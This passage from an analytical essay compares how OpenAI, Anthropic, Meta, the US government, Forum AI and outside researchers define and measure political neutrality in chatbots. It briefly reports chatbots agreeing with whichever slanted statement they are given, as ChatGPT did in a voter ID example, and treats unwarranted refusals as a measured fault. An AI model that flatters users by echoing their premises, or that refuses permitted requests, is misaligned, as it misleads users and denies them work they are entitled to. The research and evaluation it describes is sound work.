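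OpenAI's example answers show how its staff apply the rule. The model answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" gives each side a paragraph of similar length. It states as fact that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue" and that governments can use the money to improve people's lives. It qualifies most of the drawbacks with "may" or "could", and introduces the effect on investment with "opponents suggest". A conservative editor might object to this, though the difference is small and the answer does attribute the argument about fairness to proponents. OpenAI could easily fix this by attributing the main claims on both sides, or on neither.

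Deciding which questions are contested matters more than the wording of any one answer. OpenAI tells its models to answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". One example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Another is whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, where the model should answer "Yes" if the user demands one word. Hardly anyone would dispute these answers, but many people on both sides of the abortion debate would also deny that the other side has a valid perspective, and they may see an answer that takes no stance as a concession to it. OpenAI acknowledges that its principle may be controversial for this reason.

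OpenAI's staff set the company's rules for political answers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. The company also collects public feedback. It reports that people can often reach consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely. This is encouraging, although most of the people reaching consensus work for OpenAI.

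According to the same article, the Spec describes the behavior OpenAI wants but leaves out the exact training recipe because the recipe may change. An outsider can therefore read the tax example but can't find out whether anyone trained a model on it, or how much weight objectivity gets against other goals.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the spec on October 29, 2026, organized around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, writes that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in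 philosophy and practice. He thought many of the new examples were too easy to show a model what to do in hard cases.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI tests whether its models follow the rule by asking them five questions on each of 100 topics, taken from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes. The questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the border with Mexico, the most liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", while the most conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to answer without a good reason. It also gives each answer an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1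 (very biased).

Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The grader, a version of GPT-5, was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. In the earlier examples, GPT-4 graded its own drafts for MBIAS too harshly, and GPT-4o mini graded its own rewrites of crime news too leniently. OpenAI checked the grader against its reference responses, but those illustrate the company's own standard, so a mistake in that standard could pass through every stage without affecting the score, as with AllSides' summaries. To check GPT-5's grades, a panel of liberals and conservatives from outside OpenAI could grade a sample of the same answers.

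Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may lean left, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative, since the two sets weren't exact counterparts. For example, the liberal border question mentions children dying, while the conservative one asks why the government doesn't use the military.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. But most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes, homework and code. If 1 percent of its responses concern politics, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that up to 1 percent of the political ones are biased. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say what share of responses are political. It also simplifies the grader's instructions, omitting the text under each of the five faults, so outsiders can't repeat the test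 exactly.

### Two opposite requests

In its 2024 explanation of its approach to Claude's character, Anthropic considered having Claude adopt the views of whoever it was talking to or hold a set of "middle" views. It rejected middle views because a model trained on them would still have a single political outlook, though a less extreme one.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Amanda Askell, an Anthropic philosopher, was the main author, and several Claude models contributed. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side. Under the constitution, Claude should by default use neutral rather than loaded wording, give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It should also avoid false balance and speak plainly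 where the evidence is clear. The constitution doesn't list loaded words, so Claude still has to choose between terms such as "illegal" and "undocumented" for immigrants.

Anthropic's test of political bias needs no neutral reference text, because it compares a model's answers with each other. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel et al., 2025) contains 1,350 pairs of requests with opposite slants. One request might be for an essay on why the Democrats' health policy is better, and the other for the same essay about the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades both answers together. If the first essay cites evidence and the second is three vague sentences, the pair fails. Separate scores measure how often a model mentions opposing perspectives and how often it refuses.

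The method works best when the two sides have comparable cases. If courts and recounts have confirmed an election result, a model can't honestly support an essay arguing that the election was stolen with evidence as good as it can give for an essay arguing that it was fair. A model trained to maximize even-handedness might make the weak case look stronger than it is, or the strong one weaker. The paired requests also mostly reflect American left-right politics.

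Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, and Grok 4 scored 96. Anthropic's own two models scored about 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, with results broadly similar to Claude's. Shen and colleagues report correlations between the two graders of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. Their even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4. Claude failed some pairs of answers that GPT-5 passed. In some of these, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but only remarked that the issue was complex, without doing what the user had asked. In others, one side got a noticeably better argument.

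Claude's grading seems closer to Anthropic's stated goal of treating competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But the two models weighed the same grading instructions differently, so part of Llama's low score depends on which model graded it.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left because of the text available online, and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated topics, down from 7 percent for the previous model, and gave strongly slanted answers about as often as Grok did. But in Anthropic's test, Llama scored 30 points lower than Grok. Both results could be accurate, because a model can avoid refusals and strong slants and still write a much better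 essay for one party than for the other.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as neutral | No stance on contested moral questions; space in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Equal quality for opposing requests; opinions on divisive issues usually withheld | Explaining both sides; few and equal refusals |
| Who wrote the rule | Dozens of staff, with public feedback | Staff, mainly Askell, with input from Claude | Undisclosed |
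| What the company grades | Answers to about 500 questions, for five faults | Pairs of answers to opposite requests | Slant and refusals on debated topics |
| Grader | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 as a check | Undisclosed |
| Also undisclosed | Full question set and grader instructions; weight in training | Weight in training | Questions and scoring rules |

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* criticizes all three companies' tests for being proprietary and opaque, and for not measuring how people judge the answers. The charge of opacity fits Meta best and is too harsh on Anthropic, which published its questions and code under a license that lets anyone reuse them. Researchers outside the companies have since built tests based on expert panels and on ratings by readers who disagree with each other.

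### One question under two sets of rules

The companies' rules differ more in practice than their general principles suggest. OpenAI's Spec allows two answers to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" The model can say it has no opinions on it and offer to present various perspectives, or it can call the topic complex and summarize proponents' and critics' arguments.

Anthropic's instructions to Claude differ on whether the model has opinions. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation in its own apps. Under them, Claude "needn't deny having opinions" on currently contested political topics, but can decline to share them, as a professional might, and give a fair overview instead. Users get much the same overview from either company, but a user who has read that a model has no opinions will be less likely to notice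 if it describes supporters of affirmative action a little more warmly than opponents. Anthropic's rule is better on this point because it doesn't require the model to make a claim about itself that its other answers may contradict.

The two companies also differ on requests for a one-sided argument. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for an argument for limiting buildings to three stories, and the model simply makes the case. Anthropic wants Claude to present such an argument as the case its defenders would make, and to end with opposing perspectives or disputes about the facts, even if Claude agrees with the position. That ending might annoy a student preparing for a debate but help someone who comes across the text later.

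Each rule also affects the scores. OpenAI's grader doesn't penalize a one-sided answer when the user asked for one, but the same answer would lower a model's score for opposing perspectives on Anthropic's test. Using Anthropic's score as a reward would train a model to add the other side's view to every argument.

OpenAI also lets developers who build on its models change the default. In one example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model replies "No" and calls the policy inherently contradictory. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction, but promises not to use hidden instructions of its own to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

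Anthropic's instructions for its apps don't change the model, and developers who use Claude through its programming interface don't get them. Anthropic can edit these instructions in an afternoon, but a rule trained into the model through rankings and rewards stays there until someone retrains it.

### The government as a customer

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers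 may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

The order gives three examples of bias, without naming the models. One model produced images that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for other races. A third gave the answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Spec has almost the same example and requires the answer the order favors. OpenAI may have taken the example from elsewhere, because people had been testing chatbots with this question since at least 2024.

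In December 2025, the White House's budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. At a minimum, agencies must obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, such as system prompts and bias test results. The guidance sets no official test of neutrality and no passing score.

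A vendor can use its own documents as evidence that it complies. OpenAI could submit its Model Spec and bias scores, and Anthropic could submit Claude's system prompt and even-handedness results. This limits how far the government can dictate answers. But an agency that accepts such a score also accepts the company's choice of questions and grader, even if no one at the agency has examined them.

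In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, worked on a contract clause for AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to a revised draft (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The disputed points included its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The resulting policy, reported on October 1, incorporated some of the comments, and GSA issued it ahead of formal rulemaking (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Agencies could use it immediately, though Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives October 19 as the date it took effect. Some of the earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: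 Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Later in October, the Pentagon's contracting office sent its purchasing officials guidance to support the order's two principles (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

AI companies may also have adjusted their products. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within four months of the order, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's was probably a response to it, citing a line in Claude's training traits about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". In Anthropic's own post, the sentence continues "alongside more progressive viewpoints", which makes it look less like a concession to the right. OpenAI's rule on objectivity also predates the order by more than a year. The order may well have influenced when the companies published their tests and what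 they emphasized, but it wasn't the source of their idea of neutrality.

### Whose view the order makes the standard

Supporters of the order have evidence that popular models lean left. An essay in City Journal, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, describes its author's own studies. In those studies, language models more often used terms favored by Democratic lawmakers, proposed left-leaning policies and wrote more favorably about left-leaning public figures. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They also found that a small change to the prompt can make many models more neutral and more trusted.

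A government also has a legitimate interest in what it buys. If a benefits office uses a chatbot to answer the public, citizens of both parties pay for it and should get the same treatment. The order doesn't prevent a company from selling a progressive or conservative chatbot to anyone else. Its ban on hidden judgments is sensible whoever is in power. Under that rule, a federal agency could hardly accept a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against affirmative action, though OpenAI's rules generally allow such an instruction.

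The objection is that the order treats one side's ideas as the example of bias. Its definition of DEI in AI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and it has no comparable list of conservative ideas. Suppose a federal personnel officer asks a model why equally qualified applicants get different numbers of interviews. In many field experiments, researchers sent employers matching résumés and got fewer replies to those with typically Black names. The truth-seeking principle requires the model to report this. Unconscious bias is one explanation scholars have proposed, but a vendor worried about its contract might train the model to leave it out. The order wouldn't strictly require this, since it bans manipulating answers but doesn't ban mentioning an idea. But the vendor bears the risk of a mistake, because the order provides for vendors to pay the costs of shutting down a system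 if an agency ends a contract over noncompliance.

Swapping the order's example for one from the other side is a simple test of its neutrality. If a Democratic president ordered federal AI to avoid "ideological dogmas such as nationalism" and listed border security and traditional marriage among the suspect concepts, conservatives would be right to call it partisan. The two principles would stay the same after such a change of government, but the examples and definitions would change. Vendors are likely to study the examples most closely when they try to predict what an agency will object to.

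Six months before the order, the City Journal essay argued that a mandate for neutrality would be fraught because people disagree about what is fair, and that at least half the country would distrust this administration's attempt. It recommended disclosure and regular testing by independent, nonpartisan organizations. The budget office's guidance adopts disclosure more fully than independent testing.

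### Norms that arrive through state media

Governments can also influence a model's answers without writing a rule for it. The argument that newspaper archives can pass an editor's choice of words on to a model rested mostly on theory, but Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues tested a similar effect with state media in a 2026 Nature paper. They summarize the paper in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority.

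The researchers first found that in a typical training set drawn from Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, news content produced by the Chinese state was 41 times as common as text from Chinese-language Wikipedia. AI companies might filter such text out before training, so the researchers also checked whether commercial models could reproduce it. The models could, which suggests that the text was in their training data.

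The researchers then trained an open model further on state-coordinated documents. When asked a question in Chinese before this training, the model described China as an autocratic country where the central government holds power, but afterward it answered the same question by calling China a democratic country whose socialist system reflects the people's will. The effect was stronger in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues caution that models give extra weight to the documents they were trained on most recently, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same text would have if it were scattered through a full training set. The experiment still shows that the text can change answers in the predicted direction.

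Researchers asked GPT-5.5 about the politics of 38 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language. They asked about each country in that language and in English. The less free a country's media, the more often the answer in the national language was more favorable to those in power than the answer in English. Claude and ChatGPT were also more positive about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese.

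Censorship is the most plausible explanation for much of the gap, given the pattern across countries and the training experiment. A model trained on news from a press that can't criticize the president would learn that criticism is rare. The researchers found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence language models in this way, but they expect governments to try. The comparison doesn't establish which answer is neutral, though. English-language reporting on Turkmenistan or Vietnam has its own slant, and some of the gap might come from foreign critics being especially harsh.

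Suppose a developer who wants neutral answers in many languages writes one rule in English, "describe significant views in proportion to their acceptance and evidence", and applies it everywhere. In a country where the government has closed the opposition newspapers, the published record will make opposition views look marginal. A model that faithfully applies the rule to that record will give those views little space.

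### Models that resemble their makers

Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues compared models from different countries and companies in a study published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. According to Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, they had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures born after 1850, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how positive its own description was on a five-point scale. The researchers also tagged each figure with political themes, such as human rights or market regulation, to find out which values a model favored.

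Western models were generally more positive about figures associated with liberal values. Chinese models were more positive about people associated with state stability and support for China, and more critical of dissidents. The language of the question also affected the answers, as in the state-media study. But models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favored progressive and environmental figures, while xAI's Grok leaned toward conservative nationalism. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more international in outlook than one from Baidu.

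These results are hard to interpret because each model rated its own descriptions. If a Chinese model and an American one wrote the same paragraph about a dissident, they could still rate it differently, and the study's method would count that as a difference in ideology. Having a single model, or better, a mixed group of people, rate all the descriptions would separate differences in the descriptions from differences in how they are rated. A positive rating is also not necessarily a sign of bias, because some people deserve a better description than others.

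The resemblance between models and their makers could come from the text a company collected, the people who rated the answers, or written instructions. Since August 2023, China's government has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese model's less favorable descriptions of dissidents may therefore result from legal compliance as well as state control of the press, and researchers can't determine how much each contributes by studying only finished models.

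De Bie would rather see governments prevent AI monopolies than impose ideological limits on models, which runs against a mandate like the US order. He compares AI with journalism, where democracies protect a free press and don't require every newspaper to be neutral. Preventing monopolies would give users a choice of outlooks, but it would be less help to an agency that has to choose one model to answer everybody's questions.

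## An expert panel's standards turned into an automated judge

An AI company that tests its own models for political bias also chooses the questions, the standard and the grader. Forum AI, a New York startup, offers outside testing. Its founders are Campbell Brown, a former television anchor who later ran news partnerships at Meta, and Robbie Goldfarb, who worked on trust and safety there. Well-known experts don't have time to read thousands of chatbot answers, so the company turns their standards into an automated judge. Forum AI's *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* explains the method, and *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) applies it to chatbots' answers about news and politics.

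### From interviews to a judge

Forum AI begins by interviewing senior figures from journalism, politics and intelligence. It shows them real chatbot answers and asks what they noticed and what would have changed their verdict. A small group of the company's own experts then turns the transcripts into written standards. This group has a lot of influence because it decides which remarks become rules and how to word them. It looks for reasoning that recurs across experts and cases, to keep out any one person's politics.

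Other specialists, such as a think-tank economist or a reporter with decades on one beat, then test the draft standards on more answers. If they keep disagreeing about a rule, Forum AI rewrites it. Once the standards are final, two specialists label each answer separately, and a senior expert settles any disagreements to produce the gold label.

Some disagreements can't be settled by rewording a rule, and Forum AI calls these "reasonable pluralism". A larger group considers them and, if it can't agree, takes a majority vote. Forum AI acknowledges that a single gold label hides ambiguity and plans to mark contested cases.

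The last step is to tune the judge, a language model that applies the standards to answers the experts have already labeled. An AI coding agent proposes changes to the judge's instructions where it differs most from the experts, and a person reviews each round. The standards stay fixed. Tuning stops when agreement no longer improves or when the judge agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. The neutrality judge runs on Claude Opus 4.6, and a second judge, which decides whether a failed answer leans left or right, runs on GPT-5.4. Forum AI is a separate company from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it uses their models to grade answers that include those companies' own.

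### A different rule for each kind of question

The senior experts concluded that whether an answer is neutral depends on the question. They settled on a flowchart that sorts the prompt by type and then applies that type's rules. The full flowchart is proprietary, but Forum AI has published its main principles. The example prompts in this table are invented.

| Type | Example | What a neutral answer does |
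|---|---|---|
| Factual | "How many states require ID to vote?" | Gives the facts, without treating weak evidence as equal to strong |
| Directed | "Write a speech against voter ID laws." | Makes the case the user asked for; refusing is a failure |
| Loaded | "Why do politicians pass racist voter ID laws?" | Corrects the premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should states require ID to vote?" | Presents the sides evenly, without steering |
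| Open-ended | "What should I know about voter ID laws?" | Doesn't use "nuance" as cover for a one-sided answer |

(Forum AI hasn't published a separate rule for factual questions, so the first row uses its general rule against false equivalence.)

The third prompt counts as loaded because it assumes the laws are racist. An answer fails if it accepts that premise and simply lists racist motives, or if it overcorrects by calling the laws harmless and their critics dishonest. An answer could pass by explaining that supporters cite fraud and public confidence, that opponents say the laws keep eligible Black voters from the polls, and that courts have upheld some of these laws and struck down others. The second flowchart assigns a political direction to failed answers, presumably left for accepting the premise and right for overcorrecting.

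This works well for voter ID laws in general. But if the user had asked about the law North Carolina passed in 2013, a model that "corrected" the premise would be misleading them, because a federal appeals court found that the state's legislators had acted with discriminatory intent. The flowchart can't settle this unless whoever applies it knows the case.

A lot also depends on the flowchart's first step, which classifies the prompt. In an example from *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI gave four chatbots the prompts "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Claude and Gemini passed both times. Grok took the right-wing position both times and failed. ChatGPT failed both times because it agreed with whichever statement it was given. But a statement with no question in it can be read as a request for an argument or not. If the flowchart had classified the two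 prompts as such requests, which it calls "directed", ChatGPT would have done what the user wanted and could have passed.

### How closely the judge matches the experts

Two experts labeled a test set of about 160 answers. Their agreement on neutrality, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72, above Forum AI's minimum of 0.67. Their agreement on whether a failed answer leaned left, right or neither was 0.65, just below the minimum. The samples are small, so the true values could plausibly be as low as 0.60 and 0.51.

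Even so, 0.72 is far above the 0.40 that BABE's trained students reached on biased sentences, probably largely because the flowchart specifies what raters should look for. The experts agreed much less about whether individual claims in the answers were true, with an alpha of only 0.39. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and the experts could reasonably differ over how much evidence "most" requires. They probably agreed more about neutrality because Forum AI's rules for it leave less to the rater's judgment, not because neutrality is more objective than truth.

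The judge's score against the gold labels was an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's "neutral" verdicts that the experts shared, with recall, the share of the experts' "neutral" verdicts that the judge found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Forum AI calculates this for "neutral" and "not neutral" and averages the two. The judge got about 22 of the 159 answers wrong. An alpha of 0.72 implies that the two experts disagreed on about the same number, so the judge comes about as close to the gold labels as anyone could expect.

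Forum AI also reports that expert guidance makes a judge far better than a capable model working alone, but it tested this on the quality of cited sources, not neutrality. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each wrote a grading rubric from a short task description and some unlabeled examples. The expert-guided judge's agreement with the experts about which sources were bad had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code.

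That is a large gap, but part of it exists because the experts had decided that commercial content counts as a bad source, and the agents had no way of knowing this. The agents also got only one round of revision, which is weak evidence for the paper's statement that repeated prompt engineering does not close the gap. For neutrality, the obvious test is to give an untuned model the written standards and see how far below 0.86 it scores.

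### What NewsBench found

Forum AI gave four chatbots 3,135 prompts, using the versions available on May 10, 2026, which are no longer the newest. Nearly half the prompts came from Reddit, social media and forums. Experts wrote about a quarter, and the rest were synthetic, added partly to balance prompts that leaned one way.

| Model | Passed neutrality | Failures by direction | No false claims | Source quality (0–100) |
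|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each right | 75.4% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each right | 58.9% | 81.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each right | 91.1% | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each left | 57.1% | 73.7 |

Some of the failures are easy to recognize. When asked about political corruption, ChatGPT wrote that it would not call anyone corrupt without a conviction, then named Donald Trump as "the clearest top case". Other answers have to be judged against the evidence. Grok attributed most of the shortage of women in technology to sex differences in interests and "cognitive profiles". Psychologists have found sizable average differences in occupational interests, but the claim about cognitive profiles is more disputed, so an expert's verdict on Grok's answer depends partly on which research they find convincing.

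The overall failure rate of 22 percent is probably too high, because the judge's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. In the test set, about 100 of the 160 answers had failed. Suppose the judge catches 85 percent of real failures and wrongly fails 15 percent of neutral answers, which fits its reported scores. If f is the true share of failures, then

share the judge fails = 0.85f + 0.15(1 − f)

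Setting this to 0.225, the average for the four models, gives an f of about 0.11. The true failure rate would then be half the reported one, and the experts would have passed most of the answers the judge failed. A perfectly neutral model would pass only 85 percent of the time, barely more than Gemini and Claude did. The judge may make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on the test set, which would make the correction smaller. Forum AI could find out by having experts label a few hundred random NewsBench answers.

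The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages because the same judge scored all four models. Random mistakes by the judge would not produce 15 left-leaning verdicts for every right-leaning one, but its mistakes may not be random. The ratios also leave out failures with no clear lean, and they depend on the mix of prompts. A chatbot that agrees with whatever it is told, as ChatGPT did on voter ID, will look left-wing if more of the prompts have a left-wing slant.

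News coverage led with a more dramatic figure, that chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or sources 90 percent of the time (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026). This figure combines three tests, so it doesn't measure bias alone. Anthropic responded that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data. Forum AI doesn't publish its prompts, because developers could then train their models to do well on them. That is a sensible precaution, but because the flowchart is also proprietary, a company with a bad score can't easily check whether the score is fair.

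### Who sits on the panel and who pays

Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) names experts including Democratic former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, Republican former House speaker Kevin McCarthy, historian Niall Ferguson, CNN host Fareed Zakaria and journalist Salena Zito. PoweredbyAI's *Who decides what AI tells you* (2026), a copy of a TechCrunch report, adds former Secretary of State Antony Blinken and former White House cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger for geopolitics. Neither of Forum AI's papers specifies which of these people helped write the neutrality standards.

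Forum AI states in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that it has no anonymous raters and that experts with a public reputation to protect are harder to pressure. But its papers give only the job types of the specialists who labeled the answers, so readers could not hold a specialist to account for a poor judgment on an abortion question.

AI companies pay Forum AI a monthly fee to evaluate their systems, and HumanX's *Campbell Brown*, a conference biography, lists AI labs, other businesses and government contractors among those Forum AI helps. The company raised $3 million from investors including the venture fund of Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. It pays some of its experts and has given others equity, and Axios reports that others take part because they see a branding opportunity in having chatbots cite them. Forum AI compares self-evaluation to a company auditing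 its own accounts. But companies also pay their outside auditors, who have sometimes been too lenient with good customers. NewsBench's harsh scores for the largest developers suggest that Forum AI hasn't been too lenient with them so far.

Forum AI also wants to influence training. It offers AI companies new training data, and its *Expert in the Loop* invites developers who need "expert-level training data" to get in touch. The company also describes its panel as generating a training signal. It has not named a developer that trains on its data or uses its judge as a reward, so models may not yet be trained to meet the panel's standard. If a developer bought the data, its model would probably do better on NewsBench, which Forum AI also scores, because the same standards would underlie both.

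### The case for experts

Forum AI's best argument is that most people don't know enough to judge a difficult answer. A rater has to know each side's strongest case to tell whether an account of the Iranian nuclear negotiations includes it. A crowdworker who has never heard of an argument won't notice that it is missing. Two language models can also both rate an answer as balanced and miss a problem that a specialist would see.

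Forum AI supports this approach with research on expertise. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that an expert's intuition is reliable if the field has regular patterns and the expert has learned them through long practice with feedback. James Shanteau had reached a similar conclusion in 1992. Philip Tetlock found that experts did badly at long-range political prediction, but later work found that forecasters did much better if they used structured methods and regularly checked their results. Forum AI infers that expert judgment should be turned into explicit procedures, and suggests that evaluating sensitive content "arguably" meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

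It is hard to see what feedback would teach an expert to judge neutrality. A doctor who sends home a patient with appendicitis usually finds out within days, and Tetlock's forecasters improved because events could prove them wrong. No event proves that a summary of the abortion debate gave one side too much space. The editor who approved it gets letters of complaint, but because of the hostile media effect, those may come from both sides even if the summary is fair. Colleagues react too, but as with BABE's students, that may only teach the editor a shared convention.

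Experts do get feedback on some parts of the job. An expert on election law can be shown to be wrong about what a court decided, and an expert who leaves out an argument may hear from the people who make it. Forum AI's case is strong for these parts, which matter a great deal with loaded questions. It is weaker on how much room each side should get or which premises need correcting. Approval from readers on opposing sides could supply some of the missing feedback, but Wilde and colleagues reject opinion polls and ratings by non-experts because nobody has validated them as a standard for news. Nobody has validated the panel's rules as a standard either, since Forum AI has tested them only against the judgment of its own experts.

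Forum AI doesn't claim that its definition of neutrality is the only one or the best, and it concedes that a different panel of equally qualified experts might set materially different targets. It plans to test this by recruiting more evaluators. A thorough test would have a second panel, perhaps one with fewer former Washington officials, repeat the whole process from the interviews onward, and would then compare the verdicts of the two resulting automated judges on the same answers.

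The rules for sources include a decision that another panel might make differently. A chatbot's source score can drop if it cites state-controlled news media. Wilde and colleagues put Al Jazeera, which the government of Qatar funds, in that category along with Russia's RT. They exclude the BBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle, which they consider state-funded but editorially independent.

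## Approval from opposing sides as the test

Forum AI's experts decide which answers are neutral, and ordinary readers have no vote. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed almost the reverse. On a controversial question, a chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the same share approving on both sides. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and describes it as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for articles whose account of a dispute all the main parties can accept. His test relies on people's approval, though, whereas Wikipedia's editors go by reliable sources.

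In 2026 Stray and several colleagues turned the idea into a formula and a large experiment in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

### Finding the most equal answer

Each side's approval of an answer is a number from 0 to 1. One answer dominates another if it has higher approval on one side and at least as much on the other. The answers that no other answer dominates make up the Pareto frontier, where one side can gain approval only if the other loses some. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier where the two sides' approval, s₁ and s₂, is closest:

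neutral answer = the answer y on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose a user asks whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15, and a developer tests four answers, with these invented results:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the raise | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B: gives each side's main reasons | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
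| C: calls the issue complex | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| D: argues against the raise | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Both sides rate B higher than C, so B dominates C, and C is eliminated even though its gap is zero. The other three answers are on the frontier, and the developer chooses B because it has the smallest gap of the three. If the developer looked only at the gap, they would choose the vague answer, or an insulting one that both sides rated 0.1.

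The answer that does best on this test can still be unpopular. Stray guesses that the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20 percent approval from each side. Doing best on the test means an answer is the most neutral one available, not that it is neutral. This fits the argument in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

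### Twenty issues and eight kinds of answer

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they picked one standard survey question and used each participant's answer to assign that person to a side. Their 200 prompts, ten per issue, came almost entirely from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral questions to highly charged ones in both directions.

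Each prompt got eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, all of which their makers have since followed with newer models. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and a balanced answer condensed from both. The balanced answer gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended with a sentence or two on the tradeoffs. The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, who each read four of the 1,600 answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated each answer on seven statements, producing 208,152 ratings.

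The main results measure agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". "Strongly disagree" counts as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. The last two columns show the number of issues out of 20.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
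| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
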